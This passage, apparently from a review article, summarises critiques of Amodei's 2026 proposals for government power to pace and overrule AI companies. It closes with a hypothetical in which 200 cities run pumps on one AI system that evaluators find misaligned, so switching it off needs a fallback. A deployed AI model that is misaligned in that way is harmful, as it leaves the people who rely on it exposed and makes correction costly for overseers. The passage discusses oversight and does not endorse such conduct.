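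Others object to Amodei's own role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses this by giving the government power to overrule companies, including Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. But he argues that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the race also drives its rivals to move faster. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, although Lifland and Mowshowitz both support parts of them.

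Blocking the next model also does not stop the ones already in use. If 200 cities relied on the same AI system to run their pumps, and evaluators found it was misaligned, a regulator could order the cities to switch it off. They could safely obey only if they had engineers or another system ready to take over.
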